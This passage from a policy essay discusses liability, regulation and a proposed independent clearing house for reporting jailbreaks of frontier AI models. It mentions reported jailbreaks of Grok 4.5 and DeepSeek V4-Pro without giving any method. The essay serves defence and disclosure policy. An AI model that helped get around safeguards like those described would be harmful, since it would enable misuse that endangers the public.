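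There is a reasonable case for some limit on liability, because the criminal carries out the attack and no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. If courts made developers pay for all misuse, however careful they had been, some useful models might never reach the public. But a general limit would weaken developers' incentive to be careful. In the earlier example, cutting the developer's share of the harm from 30 percent to 5 percent would reduce the safeguard's value to the developer from $3 million a year to $500,000.

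A limit that applies only to developers with good safeguards would work much better. Without the safeguard, the developer in the example faces an expected bill of

0.02 × 30% × $1 billion = $6 million

a year. If building the safeguard freed it from liability altogether, it would save the whole $6 million and spend only $5 million, so it would build it. Negligence law already works roughly like this, because a developer that takes reasonable care doesn't have to pay. The difficulty is that courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable care against jailbreaks, and they have hardly begun. They would also have to decide whether the model really caused the harm, when the attacker might have found the same help elsewhere.

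### What the law requires

Legislators can set duties in advance instead of waiting for a disaster and a lawsuit. The main laws and codes on misuse of leading models are these:

| Rule | Main duties on the largest developers | Required level of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks; test safeguards; report serious incidents | "Sufficiently robust", with no number |
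| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | None |

The EU code comes closest to requiring strong safeguards. It explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. The code names jailbreaking as something safeguards must withstand. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply either way.

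The code doesn't set how many hours an expert should need to find a jailbreak, or what share of attacks a model should stop. The developer sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk and has to justify them to the EU's AI Office. The regulator can challenge that justification, but a company can defend a fairly weak safeguard if the wording is vague enough. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. If a disaster were certain to bring such a fine, the safeguard in the example would be worth an extra $6 million a year to the developer, which is more than it costs.

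The American laws mostly require openness. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and do what it said. It may not make false or misleading statements about those risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, the same amount that made little difference in the table of invented costs. A developer that promises little has less to comply with, so the law could discourage ambitious promises unless customers or journalists compare developers' frameworks and embarrass the companies with weak ones.

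xAI (2025) says that its published framework complies with SB 53. It may well be right, but FAR.AI later jailbroke the company's Grok 4.5 very cheaply. Publishing a framework and having a robust model are evidently different things.

A jailbreak reported before it does any damage usually isn't a critical incident under SB 53 either. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as certain thefts of model weights and losses of control. The law would therefore not have required xAI to tell the authorities about Barton-Cooper's report, even if it had been in force at the time.

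New York came closer to a direct requirement. The bill its legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Illinois's audits may put more pressure on developers than another published document would, since an outsider will look at what they do. But if the auditors only check whether a developer follows its own framework, a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

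A robustness requirement would be hard to write. If a law required that experts take at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, whether a model passed would depend on the experts' skill, access and tools, as the UK AI Security Institute's timings do. A more practical rule might require developers to test every release against publicly known jailbreaks and fix the serious ones within a set time. This wouldn't stop new attacks, but it would catch the old public jailbreaks that still worked on DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

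### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive jailbreaks from outside researchers year-round. It would check who the researchers are, grade their findings on one scale, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The finder would keep the jailbreak private for a limited period while the developers worked on a fix, then publish it with credit and receive a bounty funded jointly by the developers. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were, and how long the fixes took.

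Software security has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began taking reports of flaws and arranging fixes between companies. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. That is a sensible start because the center already knows how to handle flaws that affect several companies. But the project is at an early stage, and developers can choose not to take part.

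With a clearing house, a finder could warn all the affected companies without breaking an NDA, and developers would no longer be the only ones judging how serious a jailbreak was. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement for its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to share this kind of information. Outsiders can't see how much members use the agreement, and it isn't open to independent researchers.

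The comparison with software has limits. Since blocking one jailbreak may leave similar ones open, a clearing house would have to publish less detail than the CERT center does, or wait longer before publishing. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks for dangerous subjects, which criminals and governments would want to steal. It could do little about open-weight models, since nobody can fix the copies already downloaded.

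The published figures would also need careful design. A developer that invites hundreds of experts to attack its model will probably receive more reports than one that discourages them, so a simple count would make the more careful company look worse. How quickly a developer fixes reported jailbreaks is a fairer measure, as long as someone independent confirms that the fixes work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have some stake in the proposal, since both work on finding jailbreaks and FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments, but their suggestion that other experts should be able to overrule a developer's grading is reasonable whoever does the testing.

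Developers could adopt parts of the proposal without waiting for a new organisation. They could publish their grading rules and let bounty participants warn other companies and describe fixed jailbreaks in general terms. These changes would require very few resources, and Anthropic already does much of this for cybersecurity.

A clearing house can't force a developer to spend money on a fix. It would mainly change incentives by keeping a dated record outside the company. If xAI had ignored a report that an independent body had graded as severe and sent to the government, it would have found its silence much harder to hide from customers, regulators and courts.
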